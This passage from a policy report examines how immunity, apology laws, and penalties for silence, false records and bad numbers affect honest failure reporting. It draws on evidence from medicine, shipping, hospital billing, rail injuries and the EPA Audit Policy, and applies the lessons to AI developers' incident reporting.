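I.M. Matters (2012) reported a survey in which nearly 20% of US physicians said that in the previous year they hadn't fully disclosed a mistake to a patient because they feared a malpractice case. The survey covered 1,891 physicians, according to California Healthline's *Many Doctors Withhold Truth From Their Patients, Study Finds*. Some of them presumably had no mistake to disclose, so the share among those who did would be higher. *Medical error disclosure*, an article on Italy's code of medical ethics, cites a regional survey in which up to 31% of health workers said liability concerns stopped them from reporting errors.

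Such surveys record the reasons people give, and fear of lawyers may be easier to admit than embarrassment. In a survey of 538 physicians, residents and students, described by Patient Care Online, past exposure to malpractice litigation did not make people less willing to disclose errors. If lawsuits made doctors secretive, those who had been through one should have been especially reluctant to disclose.

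Doctors do seem to consider whether the patient will find out anyway. *Doctors more likely to tell when patient knows error* describes a survey about imaginary mistakes. In one, a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient, and in another, a surgeon unfamiliar with a new tool caused an internal injury that the patient wouldn't notice. Doctors were more willing to disclose mistakes that patients would discover for themselves. This fits the earlier argument that silence becomes less attractive as discovery becomes more likely.

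Hospital staff who face a greater risk of lawsuits don't always report less. For *Incident reporting systems*, Hewitt, Chreim and Forster (2016) interviewed 85 staff in two divisions of a teaching hospital in Ontario. Both divisions used the same reporting software, but obstetric and neonatal staff faced a much greater legal threat than general medical staff. One respiratory therapist explained that adult patients had three years to sue, while a lawsuit over a newborn's care could be brought until two years after the child came of age.

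The obstetric and neonatal division nevertheless used the system more, and its staff routinely reported near misses. In general medicine, nurses wrote most of the reports, mainly about falls and medication errors, and some physicians worried that a report could end up in court. But an obstetric physician argued that lawyers get involved because a patient has been hurt, so it was better to report problems and prevent the injury.

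The divisions also differed in other ways. Obstetric staff had previously built their own reporting system, and they could see changes that resulted from their reports. Their form listed specific triggers, such as a newborn's blood pH below 7, so staff could file a report without accusing anyone. They had also taken a joint safety course that Canada's obstetricians' society developed because of costly lawsuits. The threat of litigation may have encouraged reporting indirectly, by giving the profession a reason to invest in safety. Hewitt and colleagues had no independent count of incidents, so the share of incidents that each division reported is unknown.

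### Apology laws

An apology law stops a patient's lawyer from using certain expressions of regret as evidence. Massachusetts passed the first in 1986, and 39 states had one by 2019. These laws provide a narrow form of use protection, so the patient can still sue and prove the mistake from the chart or from witnesses. They cover what a doctor tells a patient, unlike the federal privilege for safety reports, which covers reports from a hospital to a patient safety organization.

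Most of the laws protect expressions of sympathy, which tell the patient little about what went wrong, but not admissions of fault. Under such a law, "I'm sorry you're in pain" can't be used as evidence in court, but "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong dose" may be. Connecticut's law also covers statements of fault. Only five states have these "full" apology laws, according to JD Supra's *Doctors, Don't Expect a Partial 'Sorry' to Reduce Liability*.

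Ho and Liu (2011), in *Does Sorry Work?*, modelled how an apology affects a patient's decision to sue. In words, their result is:

change in the chance of a lawsuit = value of the apology as evidence + effect of easier settlement − added reluctance to sue

The settlement term is positive because patients are more willing to sue if they expect to avoid a trial. Suppose the three terms are 10, 5 and 12 percentage points (invented figures). Without an apology law, apologizing raises the chance of a lawsuit by 3 points. A law that excludes the apology from evidence removes the first term, so apologizing lowers the chance by 7 points. Doctors would then probably apologize more often and face fewer lawsuits.

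This version of the model assumes that the patient already knows as much as the doctor. If the patient first learns of the mistake from the apology, that discovery might add 15 points to the chance of a lawsuit. Apologizing would then raise the chance by 8 points overall, even with the law in place, because the law can keep the apology from a jury but can't keep the patient from learning of the mistake. Ho and Liu acknowledge this possibility, which is central to the disagreement over the laws' effects.

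### Two studies with different answers

Ho and Liu used a federal database of malpractice payments to compare changes in states that passed apology laws with changes in states that didn't. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used a large insurer's records, which also include claims that ended without payment.

| | Ho and Liu | McMichael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
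| Claims covered | Only those that ended in payment | Those with and without payment |
| Doctors covered | All specialties | About 90% of US physicians in one unnamed specialty |
| Period | Incidents from 1991 to 2007 | 2004 to 2011 |
| Effect on claims | 14% to 15% more paid claims at first, perhaps fewer in the long run | More lawsuits against nonsurgeons, little change for surgeons |
| Effect on payments | 14% to 17% lower for the most severe injuries | Higher for nonsurgeons, little change for surgeons |

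Ho and Liu attribute the initial increase in paid claims to faster settlement. Suppose a year's incidents will eventually produce 100 paid claims, and 50 have settled by the time researchers count them. If an apology law speeds up settlement so that 57 have settled by then, the count rises by 14% with no additional lawsuits.

Several of their results support this explanation. The increase was concentrated among recent incidents and disappeared when they looked only at older ones, although that test relied on just four states with early laws. Claims for the most severe injuries were about 19% more likely to settle in any given year. Paid claims for insignificant injuries, which usually settle quickly, fell by 17% to 18%.

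McMichael and colleagues found that apology laws raised a nonsurgeon's chance of facing a lawsuit to almost one and a half times the national average but made little difference to surgeons. They suggest that this is because surgical patients tend to know the risks already, while other patients may not realize that anything went wrong until the doctor apologizes.

The insurer's records are better for measuring whether doctors are sued more often, because they include failed claims. But they cover only one specialty, and they start too late to show what happened before the laws passed in the eight states that had one by 2003. Ho and Liu's data cover far more doctors but can't directly show how many patients sued. The laws could have sped up settlements in general while prompting more lawsuits in the specialty the insurer's records cover.

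Both studies measured claims and payments, not apologies. Ho and Liu assumed that the laws led doctors to apologize more. If doctors didn't know about the law or didn't trust it, they may have said no more than before.

There is some indirect evidence that the laws didn't make doctors feel much safer. McMichael (2019) found that heart attack patients received more treatment under apology laws, which is consistent with doctors practicing more defensively. McMichael and colleagues even advise doctors not to apologize except as part of a hospital program. A doctor who followed that advice would disclose less, despite the law.

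### Hospitals that disclosed without immunity

Some hospitals, despite having no protection from lawsuits, have promised to tell patients about mistakes. In a communication-and-resolution program, the hospital tells the patient that something went wrong, investigates, explains the cause and tries to prevent it from happening again. If poor care caused the harm, the hospital also apologizes and offers compensation. A patient who rejects the offer can still sue.

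The University of Michigan Health System began disclosing medical errors to patients in July 2001 and had fully connected the program to its safety work by February 2003. It offered compensation when it found an error and otherwise defended itself in court. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007.

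| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost per lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Lawsuits fell by 65%, and total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospital's revenue. Some later claims were still open, but even if all of them had become lawsuits, the annual number would have fallen from 38.8 to 22.6.

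The study had no comparison hospitals. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years, and a 1994 state law had capped some damages and made suing harder. But the hospital's claims rate was flat before the program and fell only afterwards. The results are good evidence that a hospital can disclose its mistakes without a surge in lawsuits, but weaker evidence that disclosure caused the fall in claims.

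Michigan's doctors did have some practical protection. The hospital usually settled in its own name, so they rarely appeared in the federal database of malpractice payments. Any employer could similarly reduce its staff's legal risk from disclosure by bearing that risk itself, without a new law.

*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) followed 989 events at six hospitals with such a program. Only 5% led to malpractice claims or lawsuits. About 9% met the criteria for compensation, and the median payment was $75,000. Stanford Health Policy's article on the study compares this with a national median of about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice lawsuits. The comparison may make the program look better than it is, because patients who sue and win may have worse injuries. The 5% is also hard to interpret without knowing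 how many of these patients would have sued without the program.

A later study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), provides the missing comparison. It compared trends at four of the state's participating hospitals with trends at similar hospitals that had no program. New claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes didn't change significantly, and no hospital did worse. The benefit was much smaller than Michigan's figures suggest, but the results still count against the fear that disclosure will lead to many more lawsuits.

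These hospitals chose to take part. Mello, Roche and colleagues (2020) note in *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes* that some organizations have had more trouble introducing these programs than the early adopters did.

### The missing count of disclosures

Researchers have measured changes in lawsuits much better than changes in disclosure. A 2024 review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, covered 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, and grouped their results into eight outcomes. These included claims, costs, speed and patient satisfaction, but not the share of mistakes that doctors disclosed. A hospital that told patients less could do well on several of these measures, at least for a while.

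*Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* (2016) comes closer to measuring disclosure. Across 125 general surgery cases at five hospitals, staff held a disclosure conversation in 92%, explained what had happened in 88% and apologized in about 73%. These high rates cover only cases that had already entered the program, so they exclude any mistake a surgeon hid from both the hospital and the patient.

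The number of incidents that Michigan staff reported internally rose from 2,660 in the last financial year before the program to 15,650 in the 2008 financial year. Staff were willing to send in many more reports even though the hospital might tell the patient and pay compensation. But the rise had begun earlier, from 360 reports in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000, and nobody counted the incidents that staff didn't report, so the share of incidents reported is unknown. The program may have encouraged reporting, or it may have coincided with better reporting tools and more attention to safety.

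Researchers could test whether legal protection makes doctors more candid by combining a before-and-after chart review with interviews about what doctors had told the patients, but none of these studies did so. Some hospitals worry that even measuring their response to harm would create legal and reputational risk, and *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (2025) lists this worry among the problems that researchers would have to address.

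### What injured patients could lose

Protection from lawsuits may disadvantage the people harmed by the mistake. An apology law can keep a patient's best evidence out of court, particularly if the chart is vague and the only witnesses are the doctor's colleagues. In *Perceptions of the general public and physicians regarding open disclosure in Korea*, a physician told a focus group that medical negligence was already almost impossible to prove. Most members of the public still supported an apology law. Some wanted it to protect only disclosures made within a set time, which would deny protection to a doctor who admitted a mistake only after the patient discovered it.

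Lower payments are also not necessarily a success. Ho and Liu's 14% to 17% reduction for the most severe injuries saves doctors and insurers money, but patients with permanent injuries receive less. Faster settlement may offset some of the loss, since these patients wait less and may pay their lawyers less.

Similarly, Michigan paid fewer claims each year after it began disclosing mistakes. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that there may have been fewer injuries, or that an honest explanation may have satisfied some patients, but they couldn't tell which. They also recognize that the hospital might not have disclosed every error. A hospital that investigates itself and decides what it owes has an obvious conflict of interest. In the New York program, poor care caused harm in 30 cases. The hospitals judged that 9 of these patients should receive compensation beyond a waived bill, but told only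 6 of them about an offer.

The best reply to this objection is that a right to sue is worth little to patients who never learn about the mistake. Suppose mistakes injure 100 patients, and the 20 who find out receive $100,000 each. If a law halved the payments but led hospitals to tell more patients, at least 40 would have to find out for patients as a group to receive as much as before. Even then, the original 20 would each receive $50,000 less.

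Nobody knows whether legal protection would increase disclosure that much, or at all. Complete immunity from lawsuits, like the "carrot" Haykel describes for AI companies, would be even harder to justify on these grounds. If payments fell to zero, no number of disclosures could make up for the loss unless patients had another source of compensation. Michigan and Massachusetts avoided this tradeoff by leaving patients free to sue.

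## Penalties for silence, false records and bad numbers

Immunity, confidentiality and apology laws all make reporting a failure less risky. Many governments also penalise silence. An organisation can face a penalty for not reporting a failure, for putting false information in a record, or for having too many failures, and these penalties affect honesty differently.

Suppose an AI developer has 50 control failures in a month and reports 5. A penalty for silence exposes it to a fine for the 45 it left out. A penalty for false records exposes it to a fine if it signed a statement that it had found only 5, or altered its logs to match. A penalty based on the number of failures charges it for each one it reports, so it pays for 5 instead of 50. Penalties for silence and false records therefore cost a dishonest developer more than an honest one, while a penalty based on the number of failures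 costs the honest developer more unless someone else counts them.

### The duty to report accidents at sea

US law requires ships in American waters to report "marine casualties", meaning accidents, to the Coast Guard. Dugan and Utne list the main kinds, which include running aground unintentionally, hitting a bridge, losing propulsion or steering, and anything else that makes the ship less seaworthy. A ship must also report a death, an injury that needs professional medical treatment, property damage above $75,000 and significant harm to the environment. Dugan and Utne cite a 2019 case in which two shipping companies paid $1.8 million for concealing oil pollution and failing to tell the Coast Guard about a hazardous condition on board.

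The Coast Guard has recorded far more accidents in US waters than the international and commercial databases have. Dugan and Utne suggest the legal duty and the fines explain some of the difference. The Coast Guard also monitors ship traffic, so a crew may expect to hear from it anyway. They didn't test any of these explanations.

The types of accident on record suggest that the breadth of the reporting duty matters a great deal. Damage to the hull or machinery accounts for 4,579 of the 6,620 Coast Guard records, or 69%. The commercial database IHS Fairplay had only 1.9% of those accidents but 46% of the cases in which a ship foundered. People outside the ship will usually hear of a sinking, but few will hear of an engine that failed for an hour unless the law requires a report. The large number of American records may therefore reflect a broad list of reportable events as much as fear of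 fines.

### Use protection for reporting oil spills

Oil spills come under a separate law, the Clean Water Act. The person in charge of a ship must notify the government as soon as they know of a spill, and failing to do so is a crime. Prosecutors can't use the notification against that person in a criminal case, except to prove that they lied, so a captain who falsely blames another ship can still face charges.

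Until 1990, the protection covered companies as well as individuals, and it excluded evidence that investigators found by following up on the notification. Congress removed both features in the law it passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska. A company whose captain reports a spill today therefore has no use protection of its own. The same law increased the punishment for failing to report, so comparing the number of spill reports before and after 1990 couldn't show the effect of narrowing the protection.

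### False oil record books

Oily water, called bilge water, collects at the bottom of a ship's hull. Before the crew pumps it overboard, it has to pass through a separator that removes the oil and a meter that checks how much remains. Engineers record oil transfers and discharges in an oil record book, which inspectors read in port. Treating the water takes time and disposing of the waste on shore costs money, so some crews dump the water untreated and leave the discharge out of the book.

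The United States often can't prosecute a foreign ship for dumping oil on the high seas, but it can prosecute the operator if the ship carries a false oil record book into an American port. In one such case, *United States of America vs. Misuga Kaiun Co. LTD* (2021), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on a whistleblower award. Prosecutors had brought a single charge, failing to maintain an accurate oil record book, although the court described the dumping itself as the heart of the offence. Because the book has to be complete, leaving out a discharge makes it false, so a crew can't avoid the penalty for a false record by writing nothing.

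The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships also lets a court give up to half the fine to the person whose information led to the conviction. Marine Link's *Ship Owner Fined, Whistleblower Rewarded* (2007) describes a case in Washington State in which a ship's owner had to pay a $500,000 fine and $250,000 for community service. The crew member who went to the Coast Guard received $250,000, half the fine. If the whole $750,000 had been a fine, the largest possible award would have been $375,000. The owner also received four years' probation and had to hire an outside auditor to check that its staff followed a new compliance program.

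The award is discretionary. In the Misuga case, the court granted only part of the government's request, so a crew member deciding whether to come forward can't count on a particular sum.

### How an award changes the chance of discovery

An award for informers makes silence riskier by raising the chance of discovery. Suppose six people know about a failure and each has a 10% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tells is 47%. If an award raises each person's chance to 20%, the chance that at least one tells rises to 74%. In the earlier example of an AI developer facing a concealment penalty without immunity, reporting became worthwhile when the chance of discovery reached 62.5%, so the award alone would change the developer's decision. The increase may be smaller in practice because crew members fear the same captain and talk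 to each other, so their decisions aren't independent.

Hiding a discharge can involve many people. According to the US Department of Justice, the captain of the P/S Dream ordered the crew to pump oily waste overboard on the way to New Orleans in January 2023. Seamen used a portable pump to empty the tank over three days. Senior corporate managers knew of the plan, and the oil record book omitted the discharge. One crew member alerted the Coast Guard. The companies received a $2 million criminal penalty, and the captain went to prison for eight months.

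Awards could also make crews less open with their own companies, even as they help the government learn the truth. An award depends on a conviction, and a crew member earns nothing for persuading the captain to stop. Someone who notices the first illegal discharge might therefore say nothing on board and wait until the next American port to report it.

### Whether the prosecutions deter dumping

Courts are still imposing large fines nearly two decades after the Washington case. *Cases under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPs)*, a list from the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, includes a company that pleaded guilty in 2021 and was fined $2 million. Crew members knew that oily water had gone overboard over several months but didn't record it. *Foreign operator of bulk carrier convicted for concealment of pollution*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District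 of Texas, describes a $1.125 million fine for a Greek company whose ship called at Corpus Christi in April 2023.

These cases show that the penalties haven't ended the practice, but not whether it has become rarer. A list of convictions leaves out ships that treated their bilge water because their captains feared prosecution. A rise in convictions could mean more dumping, more informers or more inspections. Satellite images of oil slicks might provide an independent count of discharges.

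Some crews may respond by hiding the discharge more carefully. In *United States v. V. Ships Norway, A.S*, a US Department of Justice case, crew members moved oily waste into the sewage tank and discharged it from there, bypassing the pollution equipment. The company pleaded guilty in August 2025 and was fined $2 million. Hiding a discharge this way takes more work than leaving a line blank, and it probably leaves more witnesses and physical evidence.

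### England's duty of candour

English hospitals face a penalty for not telling patients about harm. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) explains that the duty applies to every health and social care provider registered with the regulator, the Care Quality Commission. It covers unintended or unexpected incidents during care that, in a healthcare professional's reasonable opinion, caused or might cause death or at least moderate harm.

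The provider has to tell the patient or family in person, apologise, explain what it knows and describe what it will investigate. It must also offer support and send a written account. If the provider doesn't comply, the regulator can warn or fine it, restrict or cancel its registration, or prosecute it without a prior warning. Doctors and nurses have a separate professional duty to be honest with patients.

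In 2024, the department asked the public how well the duty worked and received 261 responses. Only 23% of respondents thought providers complied correctly when an incident occurred, and 52% thought the regulator's enforcement was inadequate. Views on compliance differed greatly between groups of respondents.

| Respondents | Share who said providers comply correctly |
|---|---|
| Health or care professionals | 39% |
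| Organisations | 31% |
| Other individuals | 16% |
| Patients or service users | 4% |
| Family members | 0% |

People chose whether to respond, and those with a bad experience had more reason to do so. While the survey was open, the government-commissioned inquiry into infected blood also published its report, which criticised a lack of candour. The survey therefore can't show how often hospitals comply. But even among the professionals, who had less reason than patients to exaggerate the problem, most didn't say that providers complied correctly.

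The responses suggest that providers can obey the duty without being candid, or avoid it altogether. Some respondents described impersonal template letters, which satisfy the requirement to write to the patient. Others said staff feared that being candid would mean admitting liability, and a family member alleged that providers deny an incident until they know what evidence the family has. If that is true, those providers wait to see how likely they are to be found out before deciding whether to be honest.

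The duty also does not apply if a professional on the provider's side decides that the harm was a known complication or less than moderate. Only 21% of respondents thought that providers categorised and recorded incidents correctly. Some errors may be honest, since respondents also complained that the definitions were confusing and differed from those in the national reporting system.

Respondents said they had seen little or no evidence of enforcement, so it's hard to tell whether a penalty for silence fails to make hospitals candid or whether England has barely tried one. According to Parallel Parliament's *Duty of Candour Review* (2025), health minister Ashley Dalton said in March 2025 that the government was still preparing its final response to the review.

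Parliament is considering a much broader duty. *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026) reports that MPs unanimously backed a bill requiring public officials to tell the truth about disasters even if it damages their reputation. The bill is named after the stadium where a crush killed 97 Liverpool football fans in 1989. Police then covered up their mistakes and blamed supporters. The government has promised criminal penalties for the most serious breaches. ExecProsec's campaign page, *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, gives 7 December 2026 as the date of a parliamentary vote, so the law has no results yet.

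### American hospitals that count their own infections

Since October 2008, Medicare has refused to pay hospitals extra for treating certain infections that patients catch in hospital. It still pays if the infection was present on admission, which usually means that staff detected it within 48 hours. The hospital decides which code to put on the bill. If it codes an infection caught there as present on admission, it gets the extra payment and looks safer in Medicare's published figures.

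Bastani, Goh and Bayati (2019), in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, looked for signs of this in a random sample of Medicare stays from 2009 and 2010. They studied bloodstream infections from central lines and urinary infections from catheters. Bills from before the payment rule didn't show whether an infection began in the hospital, so they compared states with different rules on reporting harm rather than codes from before and after the rule.

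In early 2008, 26 states required hospitals to report harmful events to a state agency, but what the reports had to include varied. Bastani and colleagues identified eight states that required at least two of three things: the patient's record or billing number, a detailed description of the event, and its root cause. The raw figures for these states and for the rest of the country show opposite patterns.

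| Infections per 100,000 hospital stays | Eight states with detailed rules | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Billed as present on admission | 664 | 847 |
| Billed as caught in hospital | 86 | 78 |

Sicker patients can't easily explain this pattern. If patients outside the eight states were more prone to infection, hospitals there should have recorded more infections of both kinds. Better prevention could explain the lower number of hospital infections there, but other measures suggest care was better in the eight states. Death rates after heart attacks, for example, were 15.75% in the eight states and 16.27% elsewhere. Recoding explains both differences, because it moves infections from the second row to the first.

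After adjusting for patients' age, illnesses and other risks, Bastani and colleagues estimated that hospitals in states without detailed rules recoded 10,817 infections a year, or 18.5% of the 58,520 they billed as present on admission. They put the cost to Medicare at about $200 million. The estimate assumes that hospitals in the eight states never recoded infections, so it would be too low if any did. But it comes from separate calculations for the two infections, and their main calculation, which combines them, implies about 8,400 cases, or 14%. The cost is even less certain, because most of it comes from bloodstream infections, for which the plausible range is about $2 million to almost $1 billion.

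Checks of medical records don't establish how often hospitals wrongly record infections as present on admission. A review of 80 catheter infections at the University of Michigan found that coders had wrongly marked 18 that way. A federal review of a few hundred records across the country found very little recoding. Both samples were small, and such infections are rare.

The study by Bastani and colleagues does not show that hospitals lied. Staff at one hospital told the researchers that coders work from doctors' notes, which may be sparse. Some billing software fills in the higher-paying code automatically, and an unsure coder can leave it there. The staff also said that hiring someone to check the codes could cost far more than paying for an infection. A payment rule can therefore produce false numbers without anyone deciding to deceive Medicare, because errors that raise revenue attract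 less scrutiny than those that reduce it.

### What the detailed state rules added

A state reporting system alone made no statistically significant difference to the codes. A difference appeared when states required details, and information that identified the patient seemed the most useful. An inspector with a record number can pull the patient's chart and check when the infection began. A detailed account of the event without that number had less effect.

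The eight states didn't fine hospitals for having infections, but they could inspect a hospital and penalise it for deliberate misreporting. Their hospitals therefore faced both Medicare's penalty for a high infection count and a credible state penalty for a false record. The comparison suggests that the state penalty restrained the dishonesty that Medicare's penalty encouraged. It isn't conclusive, because the eight states were also generally richer and more willing to regulate, although Bastani and colleagues used a statistical method to reduce that problem.

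Verifiable details can reduce the penalty needed to deter misreporting. Suppose an infection costs a hospital 10 if it uses the honest code, and auditors catch 5% of recoded infections. If a hospital that is caught must pay the original 10 plus a penalty, one that cares only about money will recode unless the penalty is at least 190, since 5% of 200 is 10. If record numbers help auditors catch 25%, a penalty of 30 is enough. Now suppose Medicare doubles the cost of an honest report to 20 to encourage better hygiene. The penalties needed also double, to 380 and 60.

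In October 2014, Medicare added a further penalty for hospitals with high infection rates. Bastani and colleagues warned that this could lead to more recoding and would be unfair to hospitals that coded honestly.

### Missing injuries on Britain's railways

British employers have to report serious workplace injuries under regulations known as RIDDOR. At the time of RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), reportable injuries included major injuries, such as broken bones, and "lost time" injuries, which kept someone from their normal duties for more than three days. RSSB is the British rail industry's safety body, and Network Rail runs most of the country's tracks.

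The rail regulator became suspicious because the ratio of minor to major injuries was implausibly low. Minor injuries normally outnumber serious ones, but in Network Rail's maintenance and construction work, the number of lost-time injuries for each major one fell from 2.6 in 2005/06 to 1.1 in 2009/10. A bad back is easier to hide than a broken leg, because the worker can still come in and sit in the office. If safety had improved, major injuries should have fallen too.

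RSSB assumed that the true ratio was between 2.7 and 3, and so estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries, or 37% to 42% of the total, had gone unreported over five years. The estimate would be much smaller with the ratio of about two reported in construction, though RSSB thought that ratio was too low. When Network Rail searched its old records, it identified only 76 more lost-time injuries. It said the records lacked detail and that it could no longer follow up with the people involved.

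Later events support the higher estimate. In mid-2010, Network Rail explained the rules again to staff and contractors and began checking reports more closely. Nobody offered managers immunity, but they knew that the regulator was watching. The share of recorded minor injuries that Network Rail classed as reportable rose to 10.2%, from 3.8% in the same months a year earlier. The total number of minor injuries barely changed, so much of the problem was how managers had classified injuries they already knew about.

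### Targets, certificates and contracts

RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate. Workers kept quiet about injuries, managers gave them reasons not to report, and some contractors had an unwritten policy against reporting. Some managers, however, had misunderstood the rules and, for example, did not report an injury when the worker returned on light duties.

Network Rail judged contractors partly on their accident frequency rate, the number of reportable accidents per 100,000 hours worked. Contractors believed a high rate would lose them work, and they remembered that Network Rail had suspended one large contractor, Carillion, from bidding in 2006. Some thought Carillion had suffered partly because it reported honestly. A contractor with few accidents could miss its target because of one extra report. Some companies lowered their rate without hiding any accidents, by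 moving working hours from one project's total to another's.

The scoring system for Network Rail's own maintenance teams shows how a penalty for bad numbers can outweigh a reward for honesty. In 2009/10, a local unit lost 50 points for a reportable injury but could earn up to 60 for a good report on the accident. Those two rules alone would have favored honesty. However, the unit also earned points for certificates for long periods without a reportable injury. An average unit of 430 staff missed out on 4,300 points if an injury prevented it from earning a full year's certificate.

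Workers mostly didn't understand the scoring and thought reported accidents affected scores more than they did. When Network Rail recalculated the league table without the injury measures, no unit moved more than nine places out of 40. But managers in the bottom ten had to explain themselves to a director, and a local manager had to travel to London after each reportable accident. Staff said some senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to how long the worker would be off work.

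Workers also described informal punishments, including worse shifts, less overtime and a greater risk of redundancy. Temporary staff, who did perhaps 80% of contractors' work, feared these punishments most. A temporary worker suspended pending a drug test or an investigation received no pay, whatever the result.

RSSB found no evidence that directors had ordered anyone to hide injuries, and it didn't think bonuses were a significant cause. The directors believed the accident rate was falling and credited their safety programs. The false figures had misled the people who introduced the target, which is another harm of penalising a count. Network Rail later removed reported injuries and injury-free certificates from the league table and began monitoring the ratio of minor to major injuries at its largest contractors.

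RSSB's interviewees weren't a representative sample, so the review can't show how much each pressure contributed. RSSB thought the problem was numerical targets combined with a culture in which people expected punishment for missing them. It did not conclude that such targets always cause concealment.

### Discipline for injured American railroad workers

The US Congress heard similar complaints in October 2007, when the House transportation committee held a hearing on whether railroads' discipline policies discouraged workers from reporting injuries. Rail unions alleged that workers who reported an injury often faced an investigation into their own conduct. A railroad can present this as ordinary discipline, for example by accusing a worker who reports a sprained ankle of not watching their step.

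Congress had strengthened the Federal Railroad Safety Act two months before the hearing. The amended act bars railroads from punishing workers for reporting injuries in good faith, and workers can complain to the Labor Department. In 2008, Congress also barred railroads from disciplining injured workers for seeking treatment or following a doctor's instructions. These rules cover injuries, which the railroads' close-call program excludes.

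The Act penalises retaliation, but a supervisor whose bosses judge the unit by its injury count still benefits when a worker stays quiet. Formal discipline leaves documents that a worker can use in a complaint, but it's harder to prove that a bad shift or a missed promotion was punishment for a report. The British evidence suggests that these informal penalties can be enough to silence people.

### Which penalties raise honesty

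Penalties for false records have the strongest evidence behind them, provided that the record must be complete and an outsider can check it. Omitting an entry from the oil record book is an offence, and the award for informers helps outsiders check the book. The detailed hospital rules relied on patients' record numbers for that check. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to keep complete logs and cite the relevant entries in each report. But such a penalty works only on what someone has recorded, so a separate rule would have to require developers to keep the logs and read them.

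A penalty for silence probably makes reporting more honest when the law specifies which events must be reported and outsiders might discover them. A ship's crew knows when the engine has stopped, and the Coast Guard may know too. An English hospital, by contrast, can argue about whether harm was moderate and has had little reason to fear enforcement. The Clean Water Act punishes silence and lying while protecting honest reports, but the effect of this combination on spill reporting is unknown.

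Organisations learn to conceal failures when they face penalties for bad numbers they supply themselves. The hospital and railway evidence is imperfect, but in both cases people moved events into categories that didn't count against them. The penalty can also be commercial. Carillion's competitors worried about losing contracts, and an AI developer with full regulatory immunity could still lose customers to a rival that reports fewer failures. A government that publishes incident counts by company, or uses them to choose suppliers, could therefore undo much of what its safe harbor achieves.

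## Immunity that depends on fixing the problem

The evidence from hospitals, shipping and rail is mostly about individuals, whose protection rarely depended on whether anyone fixed the problem. We need to look at other industries to learn how immunity works when companies report themselves and have to fix the problem.

The closest existing match is in pollution control. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that discover their own violations, report them and correct them by a deadline. The agency also pursues thousands of violations that companies didn't disclose, so researchers can compare these with the disclosed ones.

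### The conditions of the Audit Policy

Civil penalties under US environmental law generally have two parts. One recovers the "economic benefit", which is what the company gained by breaking the rule, such as the price of a filter it didn't buy. The other is the "gravity" part, which depends on how serious the violation was. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA waives the whole gravity part for a company that meets nine conditions, but it can still collect the economic benefit. The conditions are:

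- **Systematic discovery.** The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system. If it found the violation some other way but meets the other eight conditions, it gets 75% off the gravity part.
- **Voluntary discovery.** The company didn't find the violation through monitoring that the law already required.
- **Prompt disclosure.** It told the agency in writing within 21 days of discovery.
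- **Independence.** It came forward before a regulator would probably have found the violation through an investigation or a tip.
- **Correction.** In most cases, it fixed the violation and any damage within 60 days of discovery.
- **Prevention.** It took steps to stop the violation from happening again.
- **No repeats.** The same or a closely related violation hadn't occurred at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
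- **No serious harm.** The violation didn't cause serious actual harm, may not have presented an imminent and substantial danger, and didn't breach a court order or settlement.
- **Cooperation.** The company cooperated with the agency.

Discovery occurs when any employee or agent of the facility has reasonable grounds to believe there may be a violation. A company therefore can't delay the deadlines by keeping the news from its lawyers. Both deadlines run from the day of discovery, so a company that takes the full 21 days to report has 39 left to finish the repair.

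Because the immunity covers only problems found voluntarily, it covers less as the law requires more monitoring. If a government copied this condition for AI and also required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, the immunity wouldn't cover anything those tests found.

Collecting the economic benefit partly answers Arlen's objection to full immunity, since the company can't keep the profits. The agency also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the other conditions, even if it didn't find the violation through systematic discovery. But the policy only guides the agency's own staff. A company can't enforce it in court, and it doesn't protect the company from lawsuits by people the pollution harmed.

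### Companies mostly disclosed missing paperwork

In 2000, the agency cited the number of users as evidence of success. About 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) used the files of 137 disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999. It compared the roughly 3,400 violations that companies disclosed in those cases with more than 20,000 violations from the agency's ordinary enforcement in the same years.

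| | Disclosed under the policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including illegal emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average proposed penalty | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency proceedings, $527,236 in court |

The penalties are the amounts the agency proposed before any discount for disclosure, so they roughly measure how serious the violations were.

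The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites in one case, and 511 of them were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. A few huge cases like this account for a large share of disclosed violations. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, reporting failures still made up more than 70%.

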